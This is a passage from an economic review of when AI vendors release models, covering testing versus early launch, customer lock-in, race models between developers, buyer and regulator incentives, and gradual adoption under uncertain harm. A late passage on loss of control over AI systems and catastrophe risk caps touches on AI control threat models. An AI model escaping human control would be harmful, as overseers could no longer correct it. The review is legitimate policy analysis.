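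Most of August and Niculescu's formal results cover the case where bugs deter adoption only mildly. In that case, a firm that delays its launch has fewer users at every later date than if it had launched sooner. They also found that when a product will be on sale for only a short time, it can be best for the firm to release it as soon as anyone will adopt it. This matters for AI because a successor may replace a model within months. Thorough testing takes up a larger share of a short commercial life, so fast progress weakens the case for thorough testing even if no rival is close.

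### Harm that a patch cannot undo

All of this theory assumes that a later repair is a reasonable substitute for an earlier one. This is usually true for a spreadsheet that crashes, because the user loses an hour and the vendor's patch then stops the problem. August and Niculescu's goodwill cost likewise builds up while the bug remains and ends when the firm removes it.

Some harms from AI remain after the vendor fixes the model. If a model helps someone steal a customer's savings or discloses medical records, a correction the next day protects others but does not help the first victim. A vendor that runs its own model can at least change or withdraw it, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), it cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded.

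In the invented example above, irreversible harm would raise the vendor's cost from bugs above $5 per customer. Once that cost passes $20, early release loses money in a market of any size, and the loss grows with the market. So the patching argument does not always favour early release. But this holds only if the vendor bears the cost of the harm. If the bugs do $50 of permanent damage per customer and $45 of it falls on strangers who cannot make the vendor pay, the vendor still counts only $5. It would then still release early, even though a later patch could not undo the damage.

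Learning from users also works poorly for rare disasters. Crash reports work well for common faults that do little damage each time. If a fault appeared once in ten million uses and did enormous damage when it did, a vendor relying on crash reports would discover it only after that damage had occurred.

### Competing for customers who will stay

Switching costs make undecided buyers more valuable to vendors. Once customers are locked in, a vendor can charge them more than a newcomer would pay. Vendors expect this, so they compete hard for the first sale with introductory offers and price wars. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) call this pattern "bargain-then-ripoff" in their survey *Coordination and Lock-In*.

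Suppose a bank that builds its customer service around one vendor's model will then pay that vendor $100,000 a year above cost for four years. At a discount rate of 10%, winning the bank is worth about $317,000. Similar vendors would each be willing to give up nearly that much to get the first contract. The bank may receive most of it as a discount, in which case the rivalry lowers the price of AI without affecting testing.

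Farrell and Klemperer say firms may also compete in less efficient ways, including wasteful marketing. Launching before the tests are finished would be another, though this is an inference from their argument. A vendor would launch early when an extra month on the market wins more customers than an equally costly price cut. That is more likely if undecided buyers care more about capability than price, and less likely if they use several vendors at once, because the first contract then secures much less of their later spending.

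Lock-in can also reduce how much a vendor loses when something goes wrong, because a customer who would need a year to move to another model may stay after a serious failure. This encourages early release, as does the high value that switching costs give to undecided buyers. Both effects are weaker when buyers have kept the ability to leave.

An established vendor may compete less hard than a newcomer. Farrell and Klemperer explain that when firms must charge old and new customers the same price, a firm with many locked-in customers puts more weight on profiting from them than on winning new ones. If the same holds for release dates, vendors with few locked-in customers would face the most pressure to ship.

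### Announcing a product instead of releasing it

A vendor can sometimes hold on to undecided buyers by announcing a product before releasing it. Farrell and Saloner showed that in markets where users gain from choosing compatible products, an advance announcement can decide whether a new product succeeds. If a firm stays silent until launch day, customers keep joining the existing product, and its growing user base makes it harder to displace. An announcement persuades some of them to wait. This can raise or lower overall welfare, because those who wait may get something better while users left on the old product become worse off.

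Customers in that model are right to believe the announcement, but Levy (1996), in *Vaporware*, studied when a firm would lie about its release date. Two firms sell almost identical products, and one of them will release an upgrade at date 3, 4 or 5. If customers know the date, they all move to that firm one period earlier and pay more than cost, because they want to be in its network when the upgrade arrives. A firm that cannot deliver until date 5 can collect this premium early by promising date 3. When date 3 passes with no upgrade, customers trust its next promise less. Levy describes successful lying as cashing in on a reputation for honesty, so it works only for a firm that customers still trust.

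An announcement can keep customers even if the product fails. *Product Introduction Strategies in the Age of Social Media* (Mukherjee, 2017) reports that when Apple announced the iPad 2 in 2011, HP responded by announcing the features of its coming TouchPad, and HP tablet users put off switching to Apple. HP then failed to deliver what it had promised.

None of these models includes safety testing, which pre-announcement could help or hinder. A vendor whose rival has just launched may be able to keep its buyers waiting with a credible promise, and use the months before its own launch for tests. But if the promise includes a date, the vendor has a deadline, and postponing the launch because of a problem found in the last week damages the credibility it needs for its next announcement. A promise to release "once these tests are complete" would avoid this, at least with buyers who care about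 the tests.

### How many buyers are waiting, and for what

Suppose a vendor can launch a model now or test it for another two months. There are *n* contested buyers. If the vendor finishes the tests, it will win 50% of them and have a 5% chance of a visible failure after launch. If it launches now, it will win 54% but have a 15% chance of a visible failure. A failure drives away a share *d* of the buyers the vendor has won. These numbers are invented for illustration.

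The vendor that tests can expect to keep *n* × 0.50 × (1 − 0.05*d*) buyers. The vendor that launches now can expect to keep *n* × 0.54 × (1 − 0.15*d*). The gain from launching early is the difference between the two:

*n* × (0.04 − 0.056*d*)

| Contested buyers | A failure drives away a tenth | A failure drives away all |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | +3.1 | −1.4 |
| 40 | +1.4 | −0.6 |

The gain or loss grows in proportion to the number of waiting buyers, so it is 2.25 times as large with 90 contested buyers as with 40. Whether it is a gain or a loss depends only on *d*, the share of those buyers that a failure drives away, and it becomes a loss when *d* exceeds about 71%. That share depends largely on why the buyers were waiting. Buyers who held out for a more capable model may put up with a failure if the model is still the best available, which would keep *d* low. Those who held out for proof of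 safety would probably leave. A large group of waiting buyers can therefore either speed up or delay a launch, and its effect is stronger than a small group's in both cases.

The 54% is an assumption about what buyers want. If they are waiting for the results of tests that the vendor would skip, an early launch might win fewer of them than a late one. The vendor would then lose by launching early even if no failure followed. The gain from launching early would also disappear if the buyers did not intend to choose this year.

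### Testing the assumptions

The example leaves out the vendor's existing customers, who may also leave after a failure. Launching early raises the chance of a failure by ten percentage points. If a tenth of existing customers would leave after a failure, an early launch would lose the vendor one extra customer per hundred on average. A vendor with 200 existing customers would lose two, against a gain of 3.1 with 90 contested buyers or 1.4 with 40. It therefore does better to launch early with 90 contested buyers and to finish the tests with 40. For a vendor like this, the number of waiting buyers affects when it launches as well as how much it could gain or lose. Buyers who commit protect the rest by giving the vendor less reason to launch early, as long as they can still leave.

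The gain from launching early also depends on what the rival does. If two equal vendors both launch early, neither gets the extra 4% and both run the higher risk. With 90 contested buyers and a tenth leaving after a failure, each can expect to keep 44.3 buyers, compared with 44.8 if both had finished their tests. But a vendor that kept testing while its rival launched would win only 46% of the buyers and could expect to keep about 41 buyers. So both would launch early and end up slightly worse off than if both had finished testing.

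The example also depends on how dangerous early release is. If every buyer would leave after a failure, launching early loses money only when the chance of failure is above about 12%. At 10%, launching early would be profitable, even though it doubles the risk from 5%. Buyers who punish failure severely can therefore still get less testing than they want if failure is unlikely.

The result depends most on the assumption that buyers see the failures. August and Niculescu point out that a security breach can go unnoticed while the software keeps running, and that attackers can exploit a flaw repeatedly before anyone detects it. If buyers notice only half of the failures in the example, the visible risk is 2.5% with testing and 7.5% without. Even if every buyer still leaves after a failure it sees, early release now gains the vendor 1.1 buyers out of 90 instead of losing 1.4, so the vendor has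 an incentive to release early.

Many failures of AI systems are hard for a buyer to see. A model can give slightly worse advice to some customers without crashing. If a fraudster uses a model to write convincing letters, the victim may never learn which vendor's model it was, and the vendor's other customers have no reason to leave. The penalty in the example works best for failures that are sudden, public and easy to trace to one vendor. For other failures, a buyer who wanted its waiting to affect the vendor's launch decision would need someone to look for faults before it signed, because it could not rely on finding them afterwards.

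## Models of AI races, and what happens when users are added

In the launch example above, two vendors released early, although each would have kept more buyers if both had finished their tests. Race models cover the same problem over the whole course of development, with each developer choosing how fast to go or how much care to take while its rivals do the same. Most of these models don't include buyers, so their implications for strategic waiting have to be inferred.

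### Races without buyers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

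Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but it also takes a larger risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. With *n* teams, the two effects balance at

*s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams run no risk at all. Enmity is the nearest thing in the model to contested demand, since a vendor that would keep its customers after losing the race has less to fear from a rival's success.

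*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) adds income during the race. Developers earn a benefit of 4 each round and compete for a final prize of 10,000. Safe developers pay 1 per round for precautions. Unsafe developers avoid that cost and move 1.5 times as fast, but they may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains.

If the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round, far more than any other payoff. When the risk of a setback is above 33%, developers would be collectively better off if all of them were safe. But developers who copy whoever is doing best settle on safety only when the risk is above 78%. Between those figures, they race and are collectively worse off for it. In a race of a million rounds, the prize hardly matters, and safe developers do better as long as the risk of a setback, or of getting caught, is high enough.

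Buyers would affect the income developers earn in each round. In a race of 5,000 rounds, the prize is worth 2 a round and current sales are worth 4. If three quarters of buyers waited to see who won, current sales would fall to 1, equal to the cost of safety, and the prize would become the main reason to compete. A long race would then be more like a short one. This is an inference from the model, and it assumes a final prize big enough to wait for. Han and colleagues have since pointed out that several AI systems may instead coexist, each with its own specialities and prices.

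Waiting might also leave developers with less to spend. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. When the same resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward in the model, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. So if waiting buyers reduced every firm's resources, AGI would come later, but it could be either safer or more dangerous.

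### When rivals can slow down together

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study whether two profit-seeking firms could hold back without a government forcing them. They did so after the heads of several AI companies publicly backed "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up.

Each firm in their model chooses a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability, *A*, is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, standing for the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is at or below the threshold there is no danger. Above it, there is a yearly chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good, and this chance stays level or grows as the gap widens. Until then, firm *i* with rival *j*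 earns

exp(*αA*ᵢ − *βA*ⱼ)

A year of racing raises a firm's own profit by about 6% (*α* = 0.06) and lowers its rival's by about 4% (*β* = 0.04). Because development costs nothing and *α* is larger than *β*, both firms gain when both advance.

Suppose the firms are level with each other and with the safety threshold. If both move at the threshold's speed, they face no danger and their profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*). With a discount rate of *r*, this is worth

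1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

times current yearly profit. If both race, profits grow at *α* − *β* but the firms face a hazard, *λ*, and the total is worth

1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)

Here *λ* is the effective hazard, the constant yearly risk that would make racing worth what it is actually worth. Pacing together pays at least as much as racing together when

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

With *g* at 0.5, *β* at 0.04 and *α* at 0.06, pacing is worth more than racing if the hazard is above 1% a year. If *α* rises to 0.10, that threshold rises to 3%. At a hazard of 2% and a discount rate of 10%, pacing is therefore worth more in the first case (11.1 years of current profit, against 10 for racing), and racing is worth more in the second (16.7 years, against 14.3 for pacing).

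This condition compares two joint outcomes. It does not settle what each firm would do on its own, and Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium results have two cut-offs:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. A firm that races gets at least the value of joint racing whatever its rival does, so it would abandon any agreement worth less.
- Between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms would prefer to pace, but a firm that slows down against a rival that always races merely gives up its position.
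- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. The danger is now great enough that a firm in the lead gains by keeping to the threshold for a while, even if its rival never slows.

The lower cut-off is the hazard above which both firms do better by pacing together. The upper cut-off exceeds it because a firm that slows down alone loses the full *α*, while its rival's progress harms it equally whether or not it slows down. With *α* at 0.06, the firms could therefore be stuck in a race at any hazard between 1% and 3%, even though both would do better by pacing.

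Even in this pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and if safety has fallen too far behind capability, the leader never stops racing. Below the lower cut-off, Fudenberg and Koh's proof that racing is the only possible outcome from a level start applies only if firms discount the future heavily. With *α* at 0.06 and *β* at 0.04, the discount rate plus the hazard would have to exceed 26%. At lower rates, permanent pacing is still impossible, but the proof does not rule out other arrangements that firms might enforce by threats.

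### What waiting buyers would do to the race

Fudenberg and Koh model firms' profits but not their customers, so everything about buyers here is inference. If every buyer spent half as much, whatever the firms' capabilities, both firms' profits would halve at every date. Pacing and racing would lose value in the same proportion, so neither cut-off would move. A loss of revenue alone therefore can't slow the race in this model. Waiting by buyers matters only if it changes how strongly profit responds to capability.

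Customers who wait would probably raise the bar for pacing, because *α* and *β* measure proportional changes. Suppose a vendor earns $10 billion a year from committed customers. A year of racing would bring in another $600 million (an *α* of 0.06), and a year of racing by its rival would cost it $400 million (a *β* of 0.04). If customers worth $4 billion had held off signing, the same sums would be 10% and 6.7% of the remaining $6 billion, and the bar for pacing would rise from 1% to about 1.7%. This calculation leaves out anything the waiting customers might spend on a better model.

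It also matters whether a better model enlarges the market or only moves customers between vendors. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) separate the two effects in an example from *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper on firms that can stop developing but never restart. Each firm's potential market grows with its own capability at a rate *m*, and the share it captures depends on its lead over its rival, with a sensitivity *γ*. When the firms are level, a firm's profit rises with its own progress at the rate *m* + *γ*/2 and falls with its rival's progress at the rate *γ*/2. Near a tie, these rates correspond to *α* and *β*. Their difference is *m*, so competition over existing customers affects the upper cut-off but not the lower one.

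With *g* at 0.5, the cut-offs come out as follows:

| Buyers | *α* | *β* | Only racing | Both possible | Only pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.06 | 0.04 | below 1% | 1% to 3% | above 3% |
| More buyers will enter the market once models improve | 0.10 | 0.04 | below 3% | 3% to 5% | above 5% |
| More buyers will go to whichever vendor is ahead | 0.10 | 0.08 | below 1% | 1% to 5% | above 5% |

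Buyers who stay out until models are good enough undermine pacing the most, because they reward progress even when both vendors advance together. At a hazard of 2%, they make pacing impossible where it was possible before. Buyers who intend to pick the leader don't rule out pacing at 2%, but at 4% they make a race self-sustaining where it wasn't before. These results are approximate because, in the earlier example, the response to a lead changes as the lead grows.

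*Racing to Ruin* itself gives competition over customers a larger role. Its numerical example sets *m* at 0.3, starts the hazard at 0.2 and raises it by about half with each unit of progress, and assumes that firms see immediately when a rival stops. If the firms split the market evenly whatever they do, capability cannot go beyond about 1.0 in any equilibrium. When *γ* is 1, it can reach about 3.5.

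Buyers who wait for safety would have the opposite effect. If they refused to sign with a vendor whose capability had passed the threshold, extra capability beyond that point would earn less. Cutting *α* from 0.06 to 0.05 would lower the two cut-offs from 1% and 3% to 0.5% and 2.5%. The formula can't represent these buyers, or buyers who will sign nothing this year, because profit in it depends only on the two firms' capabilities. Buyers who sign nothing would remove the immediate return to progress, but a firm could still spend the year building a lead to use when they came back.

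A vendor short of computing power might develop AI faster during a year without customers, because it could move some of the capacity that waiting buyers did not use into research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which builds on Fudenberg and Koh, separates the contest for the prize from the other reasons firms race, such as impatience and the danger each firm imposes on the other. It leaves to a companion paper how a company divides its computing power between customers and research.

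### Progress that rivals cannot see

Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can develop a model in secret. In an extension of the pacing model, a new capability stays inside the firm for a fixed lag before it becomes visible and begins to affect profit and danger. A firm that breaks an understanding to pace can therefore race undetected for the whole lag. By the time its rival notices and responds, the firm leads by (1 − *g*) times the lag, and it keeps that lead if both then race.

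Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing fails however short the lag is when the hazard is below the lower cut-off, and can survive any lag when it is above the upper one. In between, if the hazard never rises as high as (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing survives only up to a maximum lag. For a constant hazard of 2%, a discount rate of 10%, and *g* and *β* as before, their formula gives a maximum of about 7.3 years when *α* is 0.06 and 3.3 years when it is 0.07. When *α* is 0.08, pacing fails however short the lag is, because the lower cut-off has risen to 2%. Most AI models leave the laboratory in less than several years, so secrecy matters mainly when the hazard is just above the lower cut-off. With *α* at 0.06 and a hazard of 1.1%, the maximum lag is about seven months.

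This could make waiting by buyers counterproductive. If vendors respond to weak demand by postponing releases while continuing development, deployment slows, but rivals take longer to learn what each vendor has, and pacing becomes harder to sustain. The problem is somewhat milder in the model because a hidden capability does no harm until the firm deploys it. That would not be true of an AI system that was dangerous inside the company. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing internal progress before deployment, for instance through an outside evaluator who works inside the company.

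Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In their model, two teams with *μ* and *e* at 1 run a 50% risk when nobody knows any team's capability, and 67% when each team knows its own or everyone's. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety only once, so a team that learns it is weak can only try to win by taking more risk. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's move, which gives each a reason to hold back as long as the other does. AI companies release model after model and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's model fits them better.

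Faster information still isn't always better. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm also suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If that suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. If it is moderate, faster monitoring can eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop early, because each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. The equilibrium returns once monitoring is fast enough.

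### Users who judge the regulator

Han and several of his later co-authors have added users to models of AI development, but their models leave out most of the race. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, developers and regulators, each of whom tends to copy others in the same role who are doing better. Users decide whether to adopt AI, developers whether to make it safe, and regulators whether to enforce the rules.

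In the basic version of the model, regulators never enforce the rules. A regulator receives funding worth 4 when users adopt AI, whether or not it enforces them. Enforcement costs 0.5 and brings in no extra funding, so regulators who skip it do better and others copy them. Heavier fines for developers don't help, because regulators never impose them.

The result changes when users can see a regulator's record and adopt AI only if that record is good. The regulator then earns 3.5 if it enforces the rules and nothing if it doesn't. When regulators enforce, a safe developer earns 3.5 and an unsafe one earns 2.5 after its fine, so developers choose safety. Buyers who hold back on this condition reduce unsafe development by making the regulator's funding depend on its record.

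If enforcement costs 5, a regulator loses 1 by doing its job and breaks even by doing nothing. Conditional users then cannot sustain safety. They can also end up worse off than users who adopt regardless, if unsafe AI would still have been of some use to them. Alalawi and colleagues think high enforcement costs are plausible because testing the most advanced models takes scarce experts and a lot of computing power.

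These users don't reward an individual developer for being careful. If the regulator has a bad record, they refuse every product, so a safe developer loses the 0.5 it spent on safety while an unsafe one loses nothing. A buyer who waits for settled rules treats developers in much the same way. To reward one vendor over another, a buyer must be able to tell their products apart.

### Users who judge the developer

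Bashir and colleagues model such users. To add users who always adopt to the earlier example from their paper, suppose that adoption is worth 4 per round to the developer, safety costs 1, there is no penalty for an unsafe product, and the relationship lasts ten rounds. The developer's average earnings per round are:

| User | Safe developer | Unsafe developer | Gain from safety |
|---|---|---|---|
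| Always adopts | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Never adopts | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Tit-for-tat: adopts, checks, and leaves if the product was unsafe | 3 | 0.4 | +2.6 |

Users who always adopt and users who never adopt give a developer the same incentive to skip safety. Neither group's decision depends on safety, so the developer saves 1 by skipping it in both cases. Turning users who always adopt into users who never do lowers the developer's income but doesn't change this incentive.

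Safe development is more profitable than unsafe development when 2.6*t* exceeds 1 − *t*, where *t* is the share of users who are conditional. This happens when *t* is above about 28%, however the other users divide between always adopting and never adopting. A boycott can therefore backfire by removing customers a safe developer could have won. If 30% of users are conditional, safe development is slightly more profitable. But if a sixth of them give up AI permanently out of disgust with the industry, the share falls to 25% and unsafe development becomes more profitable.

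One can extend these payoffs to a user who stays out for three rounds and then plays tit-for-tat. A safe developer pays for safety in every round but sells in only seven, for an average payoff of 1.8. An unsafe developer still sells in one round and averages 0.4. Safety is still more profitable, but by 1.4 instead of 2.6, and it becomes less profitable than being unsafe if the user stays out for seven rounds or more. If the user could recognise an unsafe product before buying, the unsafe developer would earn nothing, and the advantage of safety with a three-round wait would be 1.8. On these assumptions, a conditional buyer who waits does encourage safety, but less with each round of waiting, because a safe developer bears its costs for longer without a sale.

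### The cost of checking

Conditional users have to check whether developers are safe, which takes time and money. Once all developers are safe, a user who stops checking gets the same product and saves that time and money, so users tend to stop checking, and developers can then drop their precautions. Each user would also rather leave the checking to others, much as firms hope to learn from someone else's adoption.

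Bashir and colleagues found three outcomes that can last:

- Nobody adopts and developers make unsafe products. This is stable if unsafe AI does users more harm than good.
- Everybody adopts unsafe products. This is stable if unsafe AI still leaves users better off than no AI, and the penalty for it is smaller than the cost of safety.
- Everybody adopts safe products. This is stable only if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety.

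In the example with no penalty, conditional users can make safety worthwhile for a time, but they cannot sustain it once others stop checking.

The cost of checking strongly affects which outcome a market approaches. In one set of simulations, users gained 4 from adopting a safe product, safety cost developers 0.5, and the penalty was only 0.1. When checking cost little, developers quickly became safe. This may be a long temporary phase, since the stability results show that universal safety cannot last at that penalty. When a check cost 0.5, the market swung between safe and unsafe periods as users relaxed and then became vigilant again. At a cost of 1, users gave up checking, developers exploited them, and adoption collapsed.

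These simulated users copied whoever was doing well. When Bashir and colleagues instead had users and developers learn from their own trial and error, safety held up better. It weakened at a checking cost of 1.5 and disappeared at 2. With more random experimentation, 56% of developers were still safe at a cost of 2, because it kept a variety of users in the market. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than any threshold.

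Users can also check less often. One strategy in the model is to check every round until the developer has been safe three times in a row, and then to check a quarter of the time. Over ten rounds this takes less than half as much checking, and the payoffs in the table stay the same. Published audits could reduce checking further by letting many buyers share one inspection.

But those payoffs assume that a developer is either always safe or always unsafe. A developer that behaved well for three rounds and then cut corners would profit from the lighter checks. AI vendors replace their models every few months, so a buyer who relaxes after three good versions may be trusting a fourth that nobody has examined. The model also assumes that a check correctly shows whether a developer acted safely, and Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that they left out partial visibility of incidents.

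### What the user models leave out

Tit-for-tat users leave freely after one bad round, whereas locked-in buyers may stay. In the example with a benefit of 4, each round the user stays adds 0.4 to an unsafe developer's average over the ten rounds. If leaving took so long that the user paid for eight rounds, the unsafe developer would average 3.2, more than the safe developer's 3. Switching costs can therefore cancel the whole reward for safety even when every buyer checks and objects. A buyer who has waited and never integrated the product avoids this lock-in, an advantage of waiting that the model cannot represent.

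The user in Bashir and colleagues' model also never chooses between rival vendors. A dissatisfied user goes without AI, so no competitor gains the customer an unsafe developer loses. In a real market, the customer might move to a safer competitor, which would strengthen the reward for safety, or to a more capable and less careful one, which would weaken it. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their model and add that it does not fully capture the race between companies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a more realistic market, in which firms bargain with a model provider and then compete for consumers, but it covers investment in safety rather than the timing of releases.

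In the user models, a round has no fixed length, and developers choose between safe and unsafe products but not when to launch them. The models can therefore show how a user's conditions make a developer pay for safety, but not how they affect its launch date. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms choose their speed from moment to moment, but there are no customers who could refuse to buy.

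## Models of social harm: whether slower adoption is safer

When buyers wait, fewer people use AI in the meantime, even if vendors keep to their launch plans. The delay prevents damage if researchers and regulators find out which uses are dangerous before those uses spread. But if the dangers appear only once people use the technology, waiting may just postpone the damage and what people would learn from it.

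### Learning as time passes

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. Nobody knows in advance whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it has the same chance of arriving every year, so each year without one makes it less likely that one is coming.

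Once a disaster arrives, every sector that uses the new technology does damage in proportion to the technology's quality. AI that writes better, for example, also produces more effective disinformation. Some sectors can then return to the old technology, but others cannot. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to remove chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

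Suppose a planner counts all the damage, whoever suffers it. The planner should switch a sector once the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck:

*N* − *O* > *p* × *η* × [*O*/(*r* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1) × *N*/(*r* − *g*ₙ)]

*N* and *O* are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies, and *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are their growth rates. *p* is the chance of a disaster this year, *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back, *r* is the discount rate, and *δ* is the damage as a multiple of *N*. The first term in the brackets is the value of the old output that the sector loses if it cannot switch back, and the second is the damage beyond what the new technology produces.

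The best path is gradual because *δ* differs between sectors. The least dangerous sectors switch first. With each year that passes without a disaster, *p* falls and the new technology's lead grows, so the planner can let sectors with a higher *δ* switch too. Switching every sector at the start would gain little, because the new technology would barely be ahead, and a disaster would leave many sectors stuck with it.

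In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the two technologies start out equally good and the old one improves by 2% a year. There is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors could not switch back, damage ranges from one to five times output, and the discount rate is 4%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

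To see why faster progress can call for slower adoption, take a sector where the damage would be twice its output, after 30 years without a disaster. The chance that one is coming has fallen to about 5%. Measured against a year of the old technology's output, the formula gives:

| Growth of the new technology | Yearly gain from switching | Expected loss from getting stuck | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
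| 2.6% | 0.20 | 0.18 | Switch |
| 3.8% | 0.72 | 1.20 | Wait |

Faster growth makes the gain 3.6 times as large but the expected loss nearly seven times as large. Most of the increase in the loss comes from discounting. Damage that grows at 3.8% a year and is discounted at 4% has a present value of 500 times the first year's damage, compared with 71 times if it grows at 2.6%. The result therefore depends heavily on the growth rate being very close to the discount rate. It also appears only after about 22 years, when adoption of the faster-improving technology falls behind adoption of the slower one. The first sectors should adopt the faster one after about 9 years and the slower one after about 18.

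Whether faster improvement calls for slower adoption also depends on the kind of harm. When the damage is smaller than the new technology's output, faster growth makes the optimal adoption path faster. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) found the same in the working-paper version when the damage was a fixed amount, regardless of the technology's capability. So the case for adopting a fast-improving technology more slowly applies to harms that both exceed its benefits and grow with its capability.

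The 40-year figure is not a forecast either, because it depends on how much better the new technology is at the start. If it were already 50% better than the old one, full adoption at 2.6% growth would take about 29 years.

### Why firms adopt too fast

A firm uses the same rule as the planner but counts only the damage it would bear itself. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the firm's share is the square root of the total damage, so a firm that would do damage of 4 counts only 2. After 30 years without a disaster, with the new technology growing at 2.6%, about 92% of sectors would have switched if firms decided for themselves, compared with 29% under the planner.

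Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. A social media platform might adopt early because it profits from AI-generated disinformation, when it should be among the last to adopt because that disinformation is disastrous for democracy. Taxing every sector at the same rate would slow adoption but could not change this order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator could do better than an unregulated market by barring the most harmful sectors from using the technology until a set date, while leaving the others free to choose.

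### Learning from use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns at the same speed regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows how much the conclusions depend on this assumption. His model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out after the first period equals the share of the economy that used it, so a society that uses no AI learns nothing.

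Suppose that using AI everywhere brings benefits of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, does damage of 4. Society values the second period at 90% of the first. If society could learn nothing, it should adopt AI only when the chance of harm is below 25%.

If the chance of harm is instead 35%, full adoption loses 0.4 on average in the first period, but it also reveals whether AI is harmful. Society stops if it is. There is a 65% chance that it isn't, in which case society continues and gains another 1, and this prospect adds 0.585 to the plan's present value. The plan is therefore worth 0.185, compared with zero for staying out. Accepting an expected loss at first in order to learn remains worthwhile up to a 39% chance of harm.

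The argument is weaker when adoption is irreversible. With the same payoffs and a 20% chance of harm, a society that could not learn would adopt everywhere at once, while one that learns from use should start with about 69% of the economy. At a 27% chance, the society that could not learn would not adopt at all, while the one that learns should start with about 45%. Learning from use therefore favors a large trial in both cases, which means slower adoption for optimists and faster adoption for pessimists. *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature* (Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that gradual investment can be best when investing more teaches the investor more.

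### How much can tests find?

The two models differ mainly in whether anyone can discover the harm without widespread use. The earlier example, with a 35% chance of harm and reversible adoption, can be extended to let society wait one period while researchers test the technology. Waiting is then worth 0.585 if the tests always detect the harm and about 0.11 if they detect it half the time, compared with 0.185 for immediate use. With these invented payoffs, waiting is better if the tests would detect the harm more than about 58% of the time.

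Acemoglu and Lensman say they made their assumption for simplicity, and defend it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans argues that tests work well when a product behaves in the laboratory as it will in the world, which is roughly true of drugs and building materials. They work less well when the harm depends on how people change their behaviour in response to the product. Tests are therefore better suited to some uses of AI than to others.

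Errors in customer service mostly fit Gans's model. Customers make odd requests that no tester thought of, and a company can usually switch the assistant off and refund the customers it misled. Waiting a year would avoid some errors, but the company would still discover many others once it started using the assistant.

Schooling is harder to classify. A short trial might show that pupils lose motivation when a chatbot can do their homework, but miss the longer-term benefits of personal tuition, as Gans points out. Some of AI's effects can only be learned by using it in real classrooms. But if Acemoglu and Lensman are right that schools may be unable to reverse adoption, this should be done in a limited number of schools.

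The case for delay is much stronger when the risk is that a model will help with cyberattacks. Testers can measure whether a model finds and exploits software flaws before any criminal has access to it, and nobody can undo the theft of records. But the vendor has to delay the release, because a bank that puts off buying the model does nothing to stop an attacker from using it.

Loss of control over an AI system is the risk least suited to learning from use, because it might be irreversible. Use could still reveal smaller failures that serve as warnings. Gan (2026), a different economist from Gans, shows in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that delay helps here only if someone uses the time to develop protections. The paper separates the danger of each month that a model operates from the danger of each step to a stronger one. Slower development spreads the same steps over more months,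 which leaves the danger from the steps unchanged and adds to the danger from operation, unless safety research reduces both.

In Gan's scenario, a regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe, and researchers must halve the danger about 5.8 times to stay under the cap. If a company devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 months in total. If safety research were half as productive, it would take 34 months, longer than the 30 months the scenario allows for all of development. Gan notes that nobody has measured this productivity. Waiting by buyers is an even weaker tool, because it does not directly affect the training of stronger models or the vendor's internal use of them.

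### Combining the two kinds of learning

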